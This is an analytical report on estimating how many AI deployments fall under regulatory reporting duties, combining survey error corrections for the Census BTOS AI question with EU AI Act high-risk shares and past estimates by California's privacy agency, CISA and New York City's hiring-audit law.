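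A firm that reports slight use of AI has still answered correctly, though. A "yes" is wrong if the firm has no AI. For example, a shop might buy a chatbot that follows a fixed script and believe the vendor's claim that it is "AI-powered". The Bureau's definition could cause similar mistakes, because it lists data analytics as a type of AI without excluding ordinary charts of monthly sales. Such errors raise the BTOS rate and could offset some of the embedded AI that the survey misses.

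A more important objection is that a regulator doesn't need to find most embedded AI, because spam filters and invoice flags are rarely subject to a reporting duty. The AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it wouldn't cover the shop's fraud score. Of the three examples, only the hiring platform would count towards E. If a hundred firms fail to report their invoice flags, the use rate will be too low, but E won't change unless the regulator later multiplies the number of these firms by a typical number of covered systems.

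This objection holds for many products, but the problem remains. A small lender might buy credit scores without knowing that a model produces them, and an employer's finance manager might not know about its CV tool. E depends on the share of firms with covered systems that answer "yes". That share could be higher than the share for all AI users, since people tend to notice software that decides who gets a job. It could also be lower, because the firms with the most covered systems are often large, and a single contact there knows only part of the business.

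Under a provider-based rule, deployers' ignorance doesn't affect the count of companies that must report. The vendor of the CV tool knows that it sells AI, and it counts as one provider however many of the 500 employers recognise that the tool uses AI. A regulator could also count the 500 deployments by asking the vendor how many customers it has, without surveying the employers.

But even where embedded AI doesn't affect the number of reporters, it may lower the share of incidents they report. An employer that doesn't know its hiring platform uses AI is unlikely to recognise a biased ranking as an AI incident and tell the vendor, which may then never learn of the harm.

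### From the measured rate to the true rate

Both kinds of mistake fit into one formula:

p = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

Here p is the measured use rate and t is the true rate. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true users who answer "yes", and specificity (Sp) is the share of true non-users who answer "no". The first term of the formula gives the correct "yes" answers and the second gives the incorrect ones. In the BTOS, a user who answers "do not know" lowers sensitivity as much as one who answers "no".

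If 100 of 300 firms use AI and the sensitivity is 0.5, 50 of the users answer "yes". If the specificity is 0.98, four of the 200 non-users also answer "yes". The measured rate is then 54 out of 300, or 18%, although the true rate is 33%.

A regulator starts from the measured rate and has to work backwards, which means solving the formula for t:

t = (p − (1 − Sp)) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

With the same values, this is 0.16 ÷ 0.48, which again gives 33%. Other values give very different true rates for the same measured 18%:

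| Sensitivity | Specificity 1.00 | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 22.5% | 20.5% | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.65 | 27.7% | 25.4% | 21.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 36.0% | 33.3% | 28.9% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 60.0% | 57.1% | 52.0% | 40.0% |

Wherever the table shows a true rate below 18%, the survey overstates AI use. A small share of non-users wrongly answering "yes" can cause this, because around a rate of 18% there are about 4.6 non-users for every user. If 1% of non-users wrongly answer "yes", they offset almost 5% of users failing to answer "yes". With a true rate of 18% and a sensitivity of 0.8, the survey overstates AI use once specificity falls below about 0.956.

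The errors also affect the trend. If sensitivity stayed at 0.5 and specificity at 0.98, the rise in the BTOS rate from 18% to 25% would mean that the true rate rose from 33% to 48%. But if people have become better at recognising AI, the true rate may have risen much less. In the example of 300 firms, suppose 71 of the 100 users now answer "yes" instead of 50. With the four non-users who wrongly answer "yes", the total would be 75 firms, or 25%, even though no more firms had adopted AI. Publicity about AI and more prominent labels in software could have had some of this effect during 2026.

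### Which values are realistic?

The Bureau doesn't appear to have published a sensitivity or specificity for its AI question, and the values of 0.5 and 0.98 are only illustrations. But existing BTOS results put some limits on the true values.

Few firms could have wrongly answered "yes" to the old question, because only 3.7% answered "yes" when the Bureau first asked it, in September 2023. Even if nearly all of them were mistaken, only about 4% of non-users gave a wrong answer, so the specificity (the share of non-users who answer "no") was at least about 0.96. If the current question's specificity were as high, an 18% rate would overstate AI use only if the sensitivity (the share of users who answer "yes") were above about 0.82.

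Specificity may have fallen since then, because the new question is broader and vendors now label many more products as AI. Under the new wording, 12.2% of manufacturers reported using AI, so specificity in that sector could be as low as about 0.88. If the same value applied to all firms, the survey would overstate the national rate at any sensitivity above about 0.45. A specificity that low would mean that one non-user in eight reports AI it doesn't have, which seems unlikely, but the survey results alone can't rule it out.

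The "do not know" answers help estimate the sensitivity. If 30% of the firms that gave this answer use AI, as assumed earlier, and every other firm answered correctly, the true rate is about 21% and the sensitivity is about 0.85. Firms that use AI but answered "no" would lower the sensitivity further. These include the firm whose finance manager is certain it has no AI and the firm whose owner doesn't count her accounting software.

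The 2025–26 supplement suggests a lower sensitivity if the regulator also counts AI that workers use on their own initiative. If the 23% of firms whose workers use AI all counted as true users, the sensitivity would be at most 0.78. But the question about workers covers six months and the regular BTOS question covers two weeks, so part of the difference may come from firms that used AI earlier but not in those two weeks.

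### Direction and size

If embedded AI counts, the BTOS most likely understates the share of firms that use AI. The "do not know" answers alone probably bring the survey's sensitivity (the share of AI-using firms that answer "yes") close to the level below which it underestimates AI use, and firms that wrongly answer "no" lower the sensitivity further. This conclusion would be wrong if false "yes" answers had become much more common since 2023, or if the regulator's definition excluded firms such as the online shop.

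The size of the understatement is still unknown. A sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98 would add only 2.5 points to the 18% rate, or about 145,000 of the country's 5.8 million employer businesses. A sensitivity of 0.5 with the same specificity would add almost 900,000. The Danish comparison supports a smaller correction, at least for AI that somebody in the firm recognises. There is no comparable evidence for AI that nobody recognises.

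The Bureau could narrow the range with a fairly small study. It could take a random sample of 300 firms that had answered the BTOS, interview staff in several departments, examine the firms' software and contracts, and ask suppliers about unclear features. If a third of the firms used AI, the sample would include about 100 users, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 0.5 to within about ten percentage points. With a specificity of 0.98, the true rate would then be between 28% and 42%, which is still a wide range but one a regulator could use for planning.

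Until then, a regulator can test several values for t, but it shouldn't put a higher rate into the formula for E and leave everything else unchanged. Firms that use AI without reporting it probably have fewer AI systems than firms that report it. Suppose that out of 100 firms, 18 report using AI and have four deployments each, while another 15 have one embedded system each that they don't report. The total is 72 + 15 = 87 deployments. Multiplying all 33 users by four would give 132, which is more than 50% too high. The estimate could also be too low, because a firm that answers "yes" because of its chatbot may have several embedded systems that it has never counted.

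## How many deployments stand behind one adopting firm, and how many would be in scope?

The BTOS doesn't ask firms how many AI systems they use, so m, the average number of deployments per adopter, must be estimated indirectly. Most adopters probably have only a few deployments, but a small number of large firms could hold a third or more of all deployments. The in-scope share, s, is just as uncertain. Published estimates of the high-risk share under the EU AI Act run from 5% to 25%, but some are shares of AI applications and others of companies. For deployments, the lower part of that range is more plausible, unless regulators start treating ordinary chatbots as high-risk.

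### Functions per adopter

The BTOS comes closest to measuring m with the 2025–26 supplement's question about 15 business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI use it in three functions or fewer. The most common function is sales and marketing (52% of users), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

These results don't include an average, but they put it between 2.3 and 6.3 functions per user. The lower limit is the average if the 57% had one function each and the other 43% had four. The upper limit comes from adding up the share of users in each function, since that sum equals the average number of functions per user. No function outside the top two exceeds 41%, so the sum is at most 0.52 + 0.45 + 13 × 0.41, or 6.3.

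Firms' plans suggest a value near the middle. LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI — but Few Are Cutting Jobs*, an analysis of the Census tables by a loan marketplace, covers firms that expected to use AI within six months and gives the share that planned to use it in each of 15 functions. The shares add up to 508%, or an average of 5.1 functions per firm. But in sales and marketing, strategy, and IT, the share of current users that use AI for the function is only 78% to 87% of the share of planners that expected to. If the same is true of the other functions, current users average about four functions each.

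A regulator of hiring or lending tools needs figures for the less common business functions. Of the firms planning to use AI, 21.6% expected to use it in human resources and 36.5% in finance and accounting. Scaling these shares down in the same way gives about 17% to 19% of current users for human resources and 29% to 32% for finance and accounting. These estimates are rough, and would be too high if firms start with marketing and only later extend AI to human resources.

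#### Two weeks or six months

The function results also seem to be based on a larger group of AI users than the 18% use rate. WeWork's *The New AI Divide* (2026), an analysis of the same tables by an office-space company, reports that 14.3% of all firms use AI in sales and marketing. If these firms make up 52% of users, then about 27.5% of all firms must be users. The strategy results give about the same share, with 12.4% of all firms making up 45% of users.

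The likely reason is that the questions cover different periods. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reproduces them. The question about functions covers the last six months, while the regular question covers two weeks. A firm that used a chatbot for a sales brochure in September and never again would count in the function results but not in the use rate. The list of functions may also have reminded some respondents of uses they had forgotten.

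The 52% may refer only to firms that had used AI in the last two weeks. In that case, that 52% would make up 9.4% of all firms, so another 4.9% must have used AI in sales and marketing earlier in the six months. At least 23% of firms would therefore have used AI during that period.

A regulator should take p and m from the same period. The two-week rate suits an estimate of the number of deployments active at a given moment. A regulator forecasting a year's incident reports would also want to include firms that use AI occasionally, such as an employer that runs the CV tool during one hiring round each spring. But these firms probably have fewer deployments than regular users, so combining the six-month rate with the regular users' m would give too high a total.

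### Why a function isn't a deployment

A firm might pay for one chatbot that its staff use to write advertisements, compare competitors and repair spreadsheets. The firm would report three functions in the supplement, but an inspector listing its software would find one system. If a deployment is one system used for one purpose, the firm has three deployments, or more if writing an advertisement and translating it are separate purposes.

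In a bank, the number of functions could be far too low an estimate of the number of deployments. The finance department might run forty models for credit scoring, cash forecasting and other purposes, and all would count as one function. The supplement's scale also stops at 15, however many systems a company has.

Counting workers' tasks would give a different number of deployments. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, among firms whose workers use generative AI, 50% use it to find information or technical help and 47% to analyse documents, the most common tasks after writing and editing. About 65% of these firms use it for three tasks or fewer. A firm that uses one chatbot for three tasks in each of three functions could have one, three or nine deployments, depending on how finely the regulator divides purposes.

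This choice doesn't affect E if m and s are based on the same division of purposes. Suppose the law covers only one of the firm's uses, ranking job applicants. The firm has one covered deployment whether the regulator counts nine deployments, with one ninth in scope, or three, with one third in scope. An error arises when m comes from a source that divides purposes finely and s from one that divides them broadly. Multiplying nine deployments by one third would then give three covered deployments instead of one.

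Other results suggest that most adopters have few specialised systems. WeWork's analysis shows that 64.3% of firms using AI made no operational changes, such as new workflows or staff training, to use it. According to the NC Department of Commerce, employees use AI for work at 22.6% of US firms and generative AI at 20.8%, so more than nine in ten of the firms where workers use AI have workers who use tools like ChatGPT. Two deployments would be a reasonable guess for a small firm with a chatbot and an AI feature in its accounting software, but a firm that makes no operational changes can still receive several AI features through software updates.

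Lists of individual AI systems would measure m more directly. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have asked British financial firms about their AI use cases, and US federal agencies publish inventories of theirs. But banks and federal agencies are unusual organisations, so their averages would be a poor guide to m in a typical business. The median US firm has fewer than five employees, as the economist John Haltiwanger points out in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026).

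### How much large firms add

An average value of m does not show how deployments are distributed across firms. The example below compares the smallest and largest US firms. The shares of firms come from Allen. The 37% use rate is the U.S. Census Bureau's figure for large firms in spring 2026, and 17% is about the national rate when the Bureau introduced the broader question. The numbers of deployments per adopter are assumptions.

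| | Fewer than 50 employees | 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US firms | 95% | 0.9% |
| Use rate | 17% | 37% |
| Deployments per adopter (assumed) | 2 | 50 |
| Adopters per 10,000 US firms | 1,615 | 33 |
| Deployments per 10,000 US firms | 3,230 | 1,665 |

Large firms make up 2% of the adopters in the two groups but hold 34% of the deployments. The average of three deployments per adopter is not typical of either group. An authority that planned inspections around that average would expect three systems at a hospital chain that has fifty.

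The large firms' share of deployments depends little on the small firms' use rate. By May 2026, the rates for the size classes under 50 employees had risen to between 19.0% and 21.3%, according to LendingTree. Using 19.5% instead of 17% would lower that share from 34% to 31%. Adding firms with 50 to 249 employees, at their May use rates and an assumed 5 to 12 deployments per adopter, would lower it from 34% to 29%.

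The assumption about large firms matters much more:

| Deployments per large adopter (assumed) | Deployments per 10,000 US firms, both groups | Large firms' share | Average per adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,563 | 9% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 4,895 | 34% | 3.0 |
| 200 | 9,890 | 67% | 6.0 |
| 446 | 18,082 | 82% | 11.0 |

The last row assumes that deployments are proportional to staff. By Allen's figures, the average firm in the top class has 223 times as many employees as the average firm with fewer than 50, so if a small adopter has two deployments, a large one has 446. Deployments probably grow more slowly than staff, because a company with 10,000 employees can use the same CV tool as one with 100. The BTOS results don't show how much more slowly, and the total in the table varies by a factor of five.

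#### What a small sample of large firms can support

The Census Bureau could add a question about the number of AI systems to the BTOS, but the sample isn't designed to estimate that number. Firms with 250 or more employees provide only 2.2% of the responses, or about 440 per round. At a use rate of 37%, about 160 of these firms would be adopters, and a third of the national total could depend on their answers.

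Those answers would probably vary widely. Suppose nine in ten large adopters have 20 deployments and the tenth has 320. The average is 50, but with 160 responses the 90% margin of error would be about 12. Pooling six survey rounds would reduce it to about 5. A published median would be less useful than a noisy average in this case. The median is 20, so multiplying it by the number of large adopters would miss 60% of their deployments.

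Even the use rate becomes less reliable when the large firms are split by industry. WeWork reports that in finance and insurance, the rate for firms with at least 250 employees fell by 10.2 points between January and July 2026, to 42.2%, while the rate for firms with 100 to 249 employees rose by 10.9 points, to 62.7%. These changes are more likely due to chance than to large banks giving up AI while their smaller competitors adopted it. If the 440 large respondents were spread evenly across 17 sectors, each sector would have about 26, and its rate could easily differ by 20 points between two rounds without any real change.

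A regulator would therefore do better with a separate survey that oversamples large firms. If the top class makes up 0.9% of 5.8 million US firms, it contains about 52,000. A few thousand detailed responses from that group would improve an estimate of E more than another 100,000 responses from small businesses.

### Where the Commission's 5% to 15% came from

The most widely quoted value for s predates the AI Act. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German AI startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, quotes the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, in which the Commission expected "only 5% to 15%" of AI applications to be high-risk.

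The study that the Commission ordered to support that assessment puts much less weight on the number. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, quotes the study as saying that its cost estimates "assume" high-risk systems make up 10% of total AI investment. The study adds that the actual proportion is unknown and will depend on how high-risk systems are defined. The 5% to 15% range appears to be a band around this assumption, not the result of counting systems.

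A share of investment also differs from a share of systems. If high-risk systems each cost twice as much as other systems and receive 10% of investment, they make up only 5.3% of systems. Neither share reflects how many customers use each system. The CV tool is one system with one development budget, but it has 500 deployments.

Another reason for caution, given in the supporting study, is that companies will respond to the law. Some vendors may drop a feature that would make their product high-risk, and some employers may stop using high-risk tools. The share the Commission needed in 2021 therefore depended partly on the rules it was proposing.

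Voss's letter mentions a much higher figure, 35%, obtained by adding up the economic output of the sectors that the high-risk rules touch. It shows how broadly the law could affect industry, but it would greatly overstate s. A hospital is in one of these sectors, for example, but most of its chatbots and spam filters would be outside the high-risk class.

### Risk by business function

*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) was an early attempt to classify actual examples. The appliedAI initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in industry, took 106 systems from a public library of examples and classified them under the drafts of the Act then being negotiated. It found 19 high-risk systems (18%), 44 low-risk ones (42%) and one that might be prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere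 from 18% to 58%.

The law has changed since the study, so its estimate of s is now mainly of historical interest. Its sample also contained between eight and 14 systems from each business function, regardless of how often firms use AI there. But the results by function are still useful when combined with data on where firms use AI. The table's last column shows what share of US firms planning to use AI expected to use it in the closest matching BTOS function.

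| Function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk | US planners expecting to use AI here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 | 62.8% |
| Research and development | 0 | 5 | 4 | 48.3% |
| IT and security* | 2 | 6 | 2 | 47.3% |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 | 40.0% |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 | 36.5% |
| Legal | 1 | 5 | 4 | 32.3% |
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 | 21.6% |
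| Purchasing | 0 | 2 | 6 | 14.6% |
| Production | 0 | 5 | 4 | 8.1% |
| Logistics | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6.3% |

*One further system in this function may be prohibited.

Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, compared with none of the 14 in marketing and sales. Marketing is the most common use among US adopters, while human resources ranks much lower. This suggests that high-risk systems should make up less than 18% of the AI systems that firms actually use.

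Weighting each function by the last column makes little difference, giving a high-risk share of 17%, with another 39% unclear. Human resources counts for less than in the original sample, but finance, legal and IT, which also contain some high-risk systems, count for more. Five BTOS functions, such as strategy and public relations, have no counterpart in the study. If they are included and none of their AI is high-risk, the high-risk share falls to about 11%.

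Even 11% is probably too high for deployments in ordinary firms, because the library describes systems built for particular business problems, whereas most adopters mainly use general chatbots. A personnel department that uses a chatbot to edit its holiday policy is using AI in human resources, but the chatbot is nothing like the systems in the study. Nine out of ten is a reasonable but rough guide for software that screens or monitors people, since it is based on only ten examples. It would greatly exaggerate the risk if applied to everything a personnel department does with AI.

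The 42 unclear cases could raise the estimate. Although appliedAI expected that companies would probably choose the high-risk class when in doubt, its discussions with the European institutions suggested that most of these systems could end up in the low-risk class. Both could happen if a cautious vendor registers a product as high-risk that an authority would have exempted. The authority would then receive incident reports about a system it had not expected to supervise.

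### A quarter of startups

The appliedAI Institute's 2026 study used the final text of the Act. Its researchers collected public descriptions of 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. A language model helped classify each use, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers could not classify 69 startups. Among the other 559, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use. Across all 628, the share would be 22.6% if none of the unclassified startups had a high-risk use and 33.6% if all of them did.

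The 25.4% is a share of startups, each classified by its riskiest use, so a startup with one high-risk product and nine harmless ones counts as high-risk. The Commission's 5% to 15% is an estimated share of AI applications. The two figures therefore aren't directly comparable, though the appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the high-risk share is well above the Commission's range.

The study's own totals show how much this matters. The average startup has 3.9 uses. If each high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, and the classifiable startups had the average number of uses, about 6.5% of uses would be high-risk. If every use at those startups was high-risk, the share would be 25.4%. A middle case treats each use as having the same chance, q, of being high-risk, independently of the others:

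1 − (1 − q)^3.9 = 0.254

Solving this gives q = 7.2%. Uses at the same startup are unlikely to be independent, since a company that sells one hiring tool will often sell another. The true share of uses is therefore probably higher than 7.2%, though it could easily still fall within the Commission's range. The institute classified each use separately, so it could settle the question by publishing the share of uses as well as the share of startups.

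To get from uses to deployments, a regulator also needs to know how many customers each product has. Suppose that high-risk startups have 20 customers each and the others have 200, with one deployment per customer. The high-risk startups, 25.4% of companies, would supply 3.3% of deployments. With the customer numbers reversed, they would supply 77%. Hospitals buy fewer systems than shops buy chatbots, which suggests that high-risk products have fewer customers on average, but the startups' public descriptions don't show whether they do.

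Startups are also an unusual group of suppliers, since many firms get their AI from large software companies and the largest deployers build some of their own. Among the 111 generative AI startups in the study, 12% were high-risk, about half the overall rate. Because generative AI is the most common kind in US firms, this lower rate is another reason to expect a lower s for deployments.

When a reporting duty falls on providers, however, a share of companies can be the right measure. An authority that wants to know how many German AI startups may have to file reports under Article 73 can use the 25.4% directly. It shouldn't multiply that figure by the number of businesses that use AI.

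### What the 2026 guidelines change

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. They aren't binding, but authorities may rely on them, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026). The draft guidelines address several of the uncertainties in the appliedAI Institute's 2023 study.

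One question was whether employment rules cover people who aren't formally employees. The draft includes freelancers, platform workers and other contractors, and applies from advertising the work to ending the relationship. This brings more deployments into scope, for example software that allocates jobs to delivery riders. A company with few employees can therefore have a covered deployment that affects thousands of people.

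The draft also limits which AI used in critical infrastructure is high-risk. AI used to supply electricity or water qualifies only if it performs one of six listed safety functions and its user is an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. The same software could therefore be in scope at a national grid operator and out of scope at a small local supplier. This lowers s. It also makes this part of E easier to estimate, because the authority can start from the state's list of critical organisations instead of a survey.

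The broad definition of biometric data, by contrast, could bring more deployments into scope. It includes typing rhythms and click patterns, which some programs use to verify customers or detect fraud. Fraud detection is outside the Act's credit-scoring category, but an online shop's fraud software could still qualify as high-risk if it analyses how customers type and click. Few shop owners would know whether their software does this.

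The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk covers only limited tasks, such as preparatory work, and never applies to a system that profiles people. A CV tool that scores applicants on their personal characteristics would presumably be profiling them, so its vendor couldn't claim the exemption by describing the ranking as preparation for a human decision.

The draft guidelines also affect m, because they treat several AI systems that jointly influence a high-risk decision as one "complex" system. Suppose an employer uses one program to extract information from CVs, another to score video interviews and a third to combine the results. An inventory would list three systems, but the guidelines would treat them as a single high-risk one. For these tools, an m taken from the inventory would be three times too high unless s allowed for the difference.

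#### Chatbots could outweigh everything else

The largest effect could come from the rule on general-purpose systems. Classification normally depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, contracts and advertising. Under the draft, a system with broad uses counts as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable and the provider hasn't expressly and consistently excluded them. Ranking job applicants is a foreseeable use of a chatbot.

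Suppose 1,000 deployments include 600 general chatbots and 40 high-risk specialised systems. If all the chatbot providers exclude high-risk uses, s is 4%. If none do, and every deployment of a high-risk system counts, s is 64%. Firms behave the same way and give the same survey answers in both cases. The low value is much more likely, because providers have a strong reason to write the exclusion into their terms. A regulator can check this by reading the terms of the few companies that dominate the market.

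An exclusion wouldn't stop a recruiter from pasting CVs into the chatbot, but an estimate of s based on providers' stated purposes would leave out this use. An authority interested in the harm itself would have to ask employers what they do with their chatbots.

### Estimating the two factors together

The product of m and s is the average number of covered deployments per adopter. A regulator can estimate it without knowing m and s separately, which can be easier for a law aimed at a few business functions.

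Suppose a law covers software that screens or manages workers. Of 1,000 adopters, about 180 use AI in human resources, if the earlier estimate of 17% to 19% is right. Suppose half of these only use a chatbot for routine writing, and the other 90 have an average of 1.5 covered systems each. That gives 135 covered deployments, or 0.135 per adopter. The implied s is 4.5% if adopters average three deployments each and 1.35% if they average ten, but the number of covered deployments is 135 in both cases. The regulator therefore doesn't need to count deployments outside the law's scope, such as spam filters.

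The half and the 1.5 are assumptions, but they are easier to check than a national average of all AI systems. A personnel manager can say how many programs her department uses to rank applicants or assign shifts, but she is unlikely to know how many AI features the whole company has.

This method still needs separate estimates by firm size, because large employers probably use more AI in human resources. HR Dive (2026) reports that 54% of respondents to an employer survey by the law firm Littler Mendelson used AI in HR, while only 6% used no AI at all. So 57% of the AI users in the survey used it in HR, about three times the 18% estimated for BTOS users. A law firm's survey isn't a random sample of businesses, so the 57% may not apply to employers in general. But if the share at large companies is closer to 57% than to 18%, applying 18% to all adopters would miss most of the covered deployments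 at the firms that process the most job applications.

The size example shows how large this error can be. Suppose 2% of small adopters' deployments are in scope and 10% of large adopters' are. Then 65 of the 3,230 deployments at small firms are in scope, and 167 of the 1,665 at large firms, or 231 in total per 10,000 US firms. A regulator who averaged the two shares over adopters would get 2.2%, because nearly all adopters are small, and would then estimate that only 106 of all 4,895 deployments are in scope.

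## How have regulators estimated such numbers, and what was later observed?

Agencies have mostly relied on assumptions to estimate the number of covered AI uses from the number of firms. California's privacy regulator first expected its rules on automated decisions to cover between 13,000 and 52,000 firms, then lowered its estimate to 5,233 after narrowing the rules. New York City, which requires employers to post audits of AI hiring tools, offers the best chance to compare a law of this kind with what employers did. A 2024 study found that fewer than one in twenty employers had posted an audit, but the researchers couldn't tell how many were required to.

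### California's 52,326 firms

In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy act, proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT). Firms using ADMT for certain purposes would have to notify consumers and let them opt out. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, prepared for the agency, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated what the rules would cost. To do this, they first had to estimate how many firms the privacy act covers. The act covers a firm if its yearly revenue exceeds about $28 million, if it buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such data.

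No database lists these firms, and most private companies don't publish their revenue. The economists therefore estimated revenue from payroll, using the share of each industry's output that goes to labour. For example, if workers receive 40% of an industry's output, a firm with a payroll of $12 million has an estimated revenue of $30 million. They estimated that 24,667 firms exceeded the revenue threshold.

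The estimate also included firms below the threshold in industries where a small firm could plausibly handle data on 100,000 people, and assumed that every firm in those industries did. This added 27,659 firms, including 500 registered data brokers, for a total of 52,326.

Behnke and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably too high. They calculate that leaving out firms with fewer than five employees would reduce one part of the total from 26,974 to 5,541, which would lower the total by 40%, to about 31,000. In the formula for E, this uncertainty affects only N, the number of firms, which is usually the easiest factor to find.

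The next step was to estimate how many of these firms used ADMT in ways the rules covered. The economists had no data on this, so they calculated three scenarios:

| Share of covered firms using ADMT in scope | Firms |
|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 |
| 50% | 26,163 |
| 100% | 52,326 |

For a minor rule about links in mobile apps, they estimated that 43% of the firms had an app and that 65% of those apps lacked the link, which gives about 14,600 firms. They had no comparable percentages for automated decisions. An AI use rate was already available from BTOS, but it measured AI used in production by firms of all sizes, whereas the California rules concerned decisions about people made by firms with high revenue or a lot of personal data.

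#### Firms instead of assessments

The California estimate has no equivalent of m, the number of deployments per adopter. This doesn't matter for the cybersecurity audits, because each firm needs one a year. The economists expected 25,167 firms to need them, which means 25,167 audits a year.

Risk assessments are different, because a firm needs one for each activity, or set of similar activities, that triggers the requirement. Behnke and colleagues note that a firm may need several but don't assume a number. They estimate the cost of only one per firm, $6,768, because they expect the first to account for most of the expense. This doesn't give the number of assessments, though it may be reasonable for a cost estimate. If all 52,326 firms had to do three each, there would be about 157,000 assessments.

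The economists also used the 25%, 50% and 100% scenarios for risk assessments, although they expected nearly all covered firms to need one. Their main cost estimate, $207 million in the first year, is the average of the three scenarios. Averaging them amounts to assuming that 58% of firms would need an assessment, and the economists had no evidence for that percentage.

#### The final 10%

The California Privacy Protection Agency later narrowed its ADMT rules. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, ADMT now means technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and the rules apply only when a firm uses it to make a significant decision about a consumer. The agency estimated that 10% of covered firms, or 5,233, would have to comply. It based this estimate on its "knowledge and expertise regarding how businesses use ADMT to make decisions".

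The new estimate is 60% below the lowest of the three original scenarios. Some of the reduction must come from the narrower rules, which would presumably no longer cover an employer whose recruiter looks at the CV tool's ranking and then makes her own decision. But the agency had only scenarios, not an estimate, for ADMT use under the old definition, so it's impossible to separate the effect of the legal change from a change in the agency's judgement. The 10% may be right, but people could easily mistake it for a measurement, when it began as an assumption, like the European Commission's 5% to 15% for high-risk AI.

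The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, still gives 52,326 as the number of businesses affected by the whole package. That total would overstate the number of firms covered by the ADMT rules by a factor of ten.

#### What the critics objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce asked two consultants to review the 2024 assessment. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, argued that the estimate of 52,326 was too low because it left out tens of thousands of companies from other states that sell to Californians. Behnke and colleagues had deliberately excluded them because the assessment was supposed to measure effects on California businesses. That makes sense for the assessment, but an authority planning enforcement would need to include these companies.

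The consultants also pointed out that one business may have several automated processes, such as scheduling staff, targeting advertisements and setting prices. This means the assessment left out m from the formula. The consultants were working for an organisation with an interest in showing high costs, but both their points are correct. The estimated number of firms could therefore be too high because of the assumption about small businesses and too low because of the missing companies, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

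Genest and Williams also criticize the assessment's assumption that known cybercrime losses were only 20% of the true total, which multiplied those losses by five. They say the 20% came from an FBI finding about the share of ransomware crimes that victims report. But ransomware made up only about 1% of the losses in 2023, and unreported crimes may be smaller than reported ones. A regulator forecasting AI incident reports could make the same mistake by applying the reporting rate for one kind of system, such as self-driving cars, to another, such as hiring tools.

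The assessment also shows that staffing can depend only weakly on the number of firms. The agency planned to handle documents from more than 52,000 businesses with half of one analyst's time, at a cost of $63,000 a year. If each business filed one document a year, the analyst would have just over a minute for each, so the agency presumably doesn't intend to read most of them closely.

### A forecast of reports

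Unlike California, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has forecast the number of reports as well as the number of organisations. Its 2024 proposed rule would require organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA expects the rule to cover up to 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years.

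The total works out to two thirds of a report per covered organisation over the whole period. Cybersecurity Dive takes this to mean that two thirds of the organisations would report, but the share that ever report must be lower because the total includes follow-up reports and repeated reports from the same organisation.

Spread over 11 years, the forecast is about 19,000 reports a year, or one for every 17 covered organisations. The forecast period ends in 2033, but according to CRN's *CISA*, the rule was unlikely to take effect before late 2025. If all the reports arrived in the eight years from 2026 to 2033, there would be about 26,000 a year, or one for every 12 organisations. An agency that hired staff for the 11-year average would then have over a quarter fewer people than it needed.

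CISA's task is easier than an AI regulator's in one respect. Its rule covers organisations by type, such as power companies and hospitals, regardless of which technologies they have adopted. CISA counts those organisations, so it doesn't need a use rate or the number of computer systems in each one. An AI regulator needs to know both how many organisations use AI and how many deployments each one has before it can forecast reports.

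Even so, the number of reports depends heavily on the reporting threshold. *Navigating Profound Change*, an article on the legal site JD Supra, warns that the proposed rule could flood CISA with reports of minor disruptions that hardly affect critical infrastructure. If CISA raises the threshold, it could receive far fewer reports from the same 316,244 organisations.

In early 2026, the forecast still could not be checked against results because the rule was not final. CISA had postponed public meetings about the rule because of a partial government shutdown and had indicated that continued funding gaps would probably delay the final version, according to *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, by the consultancy PwC.

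### New York's missing audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023, long enough ago to show how employers respond. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer or employment agency can't use an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

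The audits are public, so researchers can look for them without the employers' help. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audits and notices that a job applicant should be able to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

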